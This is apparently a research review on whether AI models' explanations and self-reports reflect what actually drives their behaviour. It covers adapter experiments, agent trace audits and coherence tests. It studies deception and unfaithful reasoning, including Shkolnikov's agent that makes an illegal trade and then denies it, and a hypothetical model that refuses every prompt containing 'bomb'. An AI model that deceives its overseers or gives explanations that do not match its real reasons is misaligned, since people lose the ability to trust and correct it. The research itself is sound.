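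To find out what had changed by step 3,000, the researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time, starting from either end of the 64-layer network, and noted when the choices and reports broke down. They broke down five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the preferences had moved to a point in the network where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use them.

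A second experiment tests this idea by controlling where the model can store the preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers. It could not report its preferences accurately when all of them had adapters, but its reports were much more accurate when only the first 10, 15 or 20 did. Having fewer trainable weights can't explain the improvement, because training only the later layers gave correlations near zero or below. This is stronger evidence than the removal experiment, because the researchers changed the location and the reports changed as a result.

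The delay is less general. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. As before, though, an adapter that reported well stored the preferences in early layers. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before it replied, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. Perhaps writing gives a model another way to reach preferences stored in late layers, but this result comes from a single run.

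### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

If reports are grounded, the weights that matter for a model's choices should also matter for its reports. Atkinson and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't require reading the reports:

1. Take the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and freeze them.
2. Train a very small adapter on top of each, using the choices of one new character.
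3. Switch the small adapter on gradually, and use attribution patching to score how much each part of it contributes to the model's choices.
4. Do the same for its reports.
5. Compare the two lists of scores, a and b.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means choices and reports rely on the parts of the adapter in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

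The researchers did this for 32 characters, producing for each a pair of models that chose equally well. The models built on the later checkpoint reported accurately and had an average similarity of 0.34, while those built on the earlier checkpoint reported inaccurately and averaged 0.08 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). Layer 38 was the most important layer for reports in both groups. For choices, the most important was layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

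Attribution scores are estimates, so the team checked them by intervention. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the same share of the effect.

However, the accurate models all came from the later checkpoint and the inaccurate ones from the earlier one, so the similarity might reflect some other effect of longer training. A better comparison uses 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. Across these characters, similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the confidence interval almost reaches zero. Atkinson and colleagues call this result "a sign of life".

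### What the test would need before use on a deployed model

The test can't yet reliably classify a single model. Similarity varied so much among the accurate models that one standard deviation below their average is 0.08, the same as the average for the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence against it. A model with low similarity might also give an accurate report that isn't grounded in what causes its behaviour. An auditor would need a cut-off with known error rates, and setting one would require testing many more models whose true preferences are known.

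The method also requires a part of the model that can be switched off. Each small adapter holds one character's preferences and little else, so the researchers could compare the model with and without those preferences. A deployed model's reasons for refusing a refund are spread through its ordinary weights, and no version of the model lacks only those reasons.

Researchers also need to control for sharing that is unrelated to the preference in question. Choices and reports both require the model to recognise the character and the attributes, and the weights for this could raise the similarity. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how easily such generic effects can be mistaken for evidence. The study used a version of the hint test in which a sentence said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common in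 three models. The models' later explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but they might still have drawn on the same internal information.

Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changed the explanation, with an effect of 0.194. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option had almost the same effect, 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert said. In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that tracked which option the expert had named. Removing it from one model's activations affected the explanation more than removing a random direction did, but removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the effect.

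A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits compared were of different sizes. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the link is "not established", because the models might use the expert's opinion in a way these tests don't detect.

As a matching control for the similarity test, researchers could compare the weights behind one character's choices with those behind reports about another character, and count only similarity above that baseline.

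Even with these improvements, the test would cover standing preferences better than single decisions, because it averages over 50 prompts for each task. It might show that the shop assistant's reports about its refund policy generally draw on the policy, without showing why the assistant refused one customer.

### Networks with a visible causal graph

Another option is to build a network whose intermediate steps are named from the start, so that its explanation can be read from its structure. Concept bottleneck models do this by predicting concepts such as "smiling" from an image and using only those to predict the answer. These models treat the concepts as independent of one another, whereas Dominici and colleagues' causal concept graph models learn which concepts to predict from which others. Training favours few arrows between concepts and penalises loops, so a person can trace each prediction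 back through a chain of named causes.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, counting both the concepts and the final answer.

| Model | Checkmark (synthetic) | dSprites (simple shapes) | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 (small photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.15 | 99.53 | 79.55 | 94.85 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.34 | 99.55 | 79.00 | 92.17 |
| Causal concept graph | 88.24 | 99.44 | 78.23 | 93.32 |

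The graph lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points compared with the ordinary network, but correcting one concept can also correct the ones that depend on it. On the face images, fixing seven mistaken concepts by hand improved accuracy on the remaining ones by about 15 points. Users can also remove a dependency they object to, such as one between gender and income. Blocking every path between two concepts reduced the effect of one on the other to exactly zero, as the design guarantees. In concept bottleneck models, about 98–100% of the effect remained after the same procedure.

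The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and label their values on the training examples, although an automatic method did this for the small photos. Missing or wrong labels can lead to a poor graph. The arrows also don't necessarily match causes in the world. In the face model, for example, "attractive" is a direct cause of "wearing lipstick", which reflects a bias in the photos.

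The concept names may also not cover everything that passes along the arrows. Each concept has a longer list of numbers computed from the image, because plain yes-or-no values can reduce accuracy. The numbers attached to "attractive" could include information about lip colour that the name doesn't mention. A shop assistant built this way would show the effect of a threat clearly if its designers had listed "threat" as a concept. If they hadn't, the effect might be hidden in the numbers attached to "order is too old".

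### Networks that predict themselves become simpler

Training a network to describe itself can also change what there is to describe. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photos or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. The training loss had two parts:

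loss = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

A network can reduce the second part by predicting better or by making its activations easier to predict. In all three tasks, the self-predicting networks became simpler on two measures, the spread of the final-layer weights and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. A larger w₂ generally meant a simpler network on the second measure. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews. The two smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when w₂ was high.

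This kind of self-prediction is far from self-explanation. In the digit networks, the final layer had to predict the activations of the layer it reads from, so it could succeed by copying its input. The activations also had no meaning to humans.

Training that rewards a system for being predictable may change its behaviour to fit its explanations, so the resulting behaviour still matters. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's explanations by how well they help an outsider predict its behaviour. It gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". Such a model could explain itself perfectly, but it would refuse harmless history questions that contain the word and answer dangerous questions that avoid it.

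## Can agents explain actions taken over many steps?

Agents can explain some actions taken over many steps, mainly when the causes are in a plan, a log or a stored note that people can read and change. Language-model agents' stated reasons fit simple decisions better than complicated ones, and their reports about internal states can change with wording irrelevant to the task.

Suppose the shop assistant now works as an agent over several days. On Monday a customer threatens to dispute a payment, and the agent writes "high dispute risk" in the customer's file. On Thursday the same customer politely asks for a refund in a new conversation. The agent looks up the order date, reads the file and refuses. The threat does not appear in Thursday's conversation, and the network itself contains no record of it.

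A full explanation of what an agent did over many steps may have to cover its goal, beliefs, stored notes, tool results and earlier actions. Causes outside the network are often easier to test than activations, because an engineer can delete a stored note and rerun the conversation. But changing an early step can alter everything that follows, so the effect of one cause is harder to isolate when the agent takes many steps.

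### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Explaining an action often requires knowing what the agent expected it to achieve. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions under enough changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof reads the model off the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a traffic jam, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A researcher can use its bets to find the chance that rain causes a jam:

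1. Make it rain, and tell the agent. It bets on a jam.
2. Make it rain but keep the roads clear, and tell the agent. It bets on no jam.
3. Use the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise. Tell the agent q, and find the value at which its bet flips.

If rain leads to a jam with probability p, the chance of a jam in step 3 is q × p, so the best bet flips when q × p = 0.5. A flip at q = 0.625 means that p is 0.8. In dry weather the agent bets on no jam, so the second intervention must force one, for example by blocking the road. If p is now the chance of a jam in dry weather, the overall chance is q × p + (1 − q), and a flip at q = 0.714 means that p is about 0.3. The researcher has learned that rain makes jams more likely without asking the agent about rain.

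With a perfect agent, this approach recovers the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the score, apart from rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent is imperfect, small losses in score cause proportionally small errors, and the approach may miss weak causal links. The researcher must already know the variables and the scoring rule. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which excludes most tasks with many steps.

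Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that do change their environment. The researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as opening a door at most k times in n tries or more than k times. The value of k at which the choice flips reveals how often a try succeeds. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

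√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1. The behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes gives no information about these probabilities.

This proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of that state, and requires only that they perform well on average. Such agents must keep a memory that distinguishes situations with different likely futures.

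Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of each action's likely effects does not generally determine what would have happened after a different action, a limit that matters for explanations. Suppose two doors each open half the time. They might always open together, or one might open exactly when the other is stuck. Both cases give the same success rates, but only in the second would an agent that failed at the left door have got through the right one.

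These theorems concern an agent's model of its environment, which an outsider extracts by testing the agent's choices. None of them shows that the agent has a model of its own goals, memory or way of choosing, or that it can put what it knows about the environment into words.

### Causal chains in reinforcement learning

Early causal explanations in reinforcement learning relied on people to draw the causal graph. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes action influence models, which used such graphs to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent's actions.

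Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the state, the action and the next state at each time step.
2. Draw an arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable if the two remain dependent when all the other current variables are held fixed.
3. Train a small network to predict each next-step variable from its direct causes. Its attention weights estimate how much each cause matters under a given action.
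4. Simulate the next several steps using the agent's usual way of choosing actions, drop the weak links, and highlight every path that leads to a reward.

The highlighted paths form a causal chain. For example, if a robot vacuum in a world with two squares moves right, the chain might be that the move changes its position, which lets it clean the second square, which earns a reward. The user can also request a chain for an action the agent did not take.

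Yu and colleagues report that agents trained with this sparse model performed almost as well as agents trained with a densely connected one. They argue that using the same model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. This is an advantage over a model fitted afterwards, but the causal chain still describes an action's consequences, and the policy may have learned to choose the action because of only some of them.

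*CausalXRL* (2026) fits a causal model after training, so it also works for agents trained without one. Its tests covered behaviour prediction and causal structure in four standard environments. In an exploratory study, experts found the explanations useful for interpreting the agents' strategies. Scaling the method to hundreds of variables remains difficult.

Some apparent successes reveal little about the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the importance of a state variable by how strongly it affects the next state. The resulting explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random explanations, a very weak baseline. The measure also describes how the environment responds to a variable, but explaining a decision requires knowing how the agent responds to it.

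### Robots that plan

Many robots choose actions with a planner, which lists what each action requires and what it changes. Such a robot can explain that it is approaching a trolley because it must be close to the trolley to pick it up. If the planner controls the robot, this explanation is accurate and grounded, because the planner chose the action to meet that requirement.

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) review this work and note that people usually want to know why a robot did one thing instead of another. To explain this, one method adds the person's alternative as a constraint, plans again and compares the two plans. The authors also compare nine ways of representing a robot's knowledge, placing six at the level of intervention and only three at the level of counterfactuals.

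An agent's plan doesn't explain events that the plan didn't anticipate. In an imagined example, a robot carrying a box hits an unseen pothole and the box falls. The robot could replay the event in an internal simulator with different possible causes, and keep the one that best reproduces its sensor readings. Converting between the simulator's numbers and concepts such as "pothole" remains an open problem. The review appeared in October 2026, but its count of publications stops in January 2024, so it is a poor guide to the newest robots.

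### Auditing language-model agents

A language-model agent's log contains much of the information needed to explain its actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, separate from the agent, that turns the log into an explanation and flags unsupported claims and unjustified actions. In human and automated evaluations, the system did better than a language model that was simply asked to write the explanation. A log can confirm that the refund agent read the customer's file before refusing, but showing that the file changed its decision requires an experiment.

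In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) ran such experiments on written reasoning. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question step by step. Khanzadeh then reversed the logic of the first step, let the agent continue from there, and had another model judge how similar the new answer was to the old one.

| Kind of question | Answer essentially unchanged (%) | Average change in the answer (0 to 1) |
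|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92 | 0.06 |
| Science | 96 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 0.33 |

Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "theatre", but the test can't establish this because the agent rewrote every step after the altered one, and often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. In those cases, the later reasoning may well have caused the answer. The sample size is also unclear. The paper mentions 500 questions but reports an overall rate of 76.7% from 30 audits, while the first two percentages in the table would require at least 35 audits in total.

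*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents playing poker, where they face a longer series of decisions. Before each action, an agent had to state its reasons in a fixed format. It also kept numerical profiles of its opponents' traits, such as aggressiveness. A rule-based checker and other language models then compared the reasons with the action and with facts such as the odds.

Before any shared cards appeared, most explanations fitted the action and the facts. Afterwards, many more contained contradictions, implausible justifications or important omissions. The rate of these problems then stayed similar through the later stages of the game. The language-model judges agreed only moderately with the rule-based checks, and less in the later stages, so some of the change may come from unreliable judging.

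Wang and colleagues also tested whether the profiles affected play. They changed one trait in a profile, kept everything else the same and reran the decision, with 50 runs for each model and direction of change. The action changed in 26–27% of cases, and 88–89% of the shifts were in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the profiles influence decisions, as they must for an explanation such as "I folded because this player rarely bluffs" to be true. It does not show that the agents correctly report when a profile changed their decision.

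### When a goal explains an action

People often explain actions by their goals, and an agent might say that it refused a refund to avoid a payment dispute. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that its consequences had changed. An engineer could apply this idea to the refund agent in three ways:

- **Remove the payoff.** Tell the agent that the customer paid in cash, so no card dispute is possible. It should become more willing to give the refund.
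- **Block the usual method.** Prevent the agent from refusing. It should look for another way to avoid a dispute, such as offering store credit.
- **Change something irrelevant.** Alter the product's colour, for example. The agent should behave as before.

If the agent still refuses the customer who paid in cash, a fixed rule to refuse anyone with a warning in their file would explain its behaviour better than the goal.

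Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a similar test for an agent that makes an illegal trade and then denies it. The test compares this denial, which protects the agent's profit, with confessing to a trade that never happened, which would gain it nothing. If the agent favours false statements only when they benefit it, the benefit probably contributes to its choice. If it favours both kinds about equally, it may just be inaccurate. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some behaviour that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind it, but also that what the listener knew could affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

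A goal that drives an agent's behaviour may have come from the prompt or from training. An agent told to play a profit-seeking trader may need to cite that instruction to fully explain its actions.

A reason that an agent gives after an action may not have existed before it. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is supposed to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, reply "DONE" and reveal the number later. If the model's state is identical in every game until the final reply, and random sampling then produces different numbers, the model can't have picked each number in advance. Agents can avoid this problem by recording their reasons before each action, as the poker agents did, although a recorded reason may still not be the cause of the action.

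### Measuring coherence over time

An engineer could test the coherence of the refund agent's explanations with four comparisons.

| Comparison | What to do | Example of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Ask the same question in separate copies of the run | The agent cites the file in one copy and the order date in another |
| Rewordings | Ask "Why did you refuse?" and "What decided this case?" | The reason depends on the wording |
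| Points in a run | Ask just after the refusal and again ten steps later | The reason changes although nothing relevant has happened |
| Later actions | Present a new case to which the stated reason applies | The agent acts against its stated reason |

Separate copies are important because an agent that can see its first answer may repeat it. A simple score is the share of pairs of explanations that name the same cause. If four of five explanations cite the file and one cites the date, six of the ten pairs match, so the score is 0.6. Researchers should also delete the warning from the file and check that the explanation changes when the decision does, because an agent that always cites the 30-day rule would get a perfect score.

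*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests how rewording a prompt affects models' predictions about their own answers, although it covers only single answers. Models that had seen only one of two inputs, such as the text without the picture, predicted how their answer would change with the other. Removing a cue from the prompt raised the median predicted rate of change on a film dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings and two models, the answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

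In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) measured models' self-reports at successive points in a run. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, worked on a task that was secretly impossible and rated their distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as resetting their internal state but did nothing to the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, and a neutral tool had a smaller effect in every model. The tool's description was enough to produce the drop. In two of the models, an instruction to report only on task progress did not suppress the drop.

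These ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task, but they might still accurately report a state altered by the tool's description. They give no reasons for actions, so the experiment does not show how stable an agent's reasons would be.

*Self-CTRL* tests a model's predictions about its later actions in a separate conversation. For example, a model that says it refuses requests to promote discrimination should refuse a concrete request of that kind. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that such claims can contain little information about the particular model. When models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way, other models' answers to the same question predicted their behaviour as well as their own answers did, or better. In one version, 72% of models' predictions about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about AI models generally.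 A model that always predicts zero is consistent across questions, so the mistake can be found only by checking its later behaviour.
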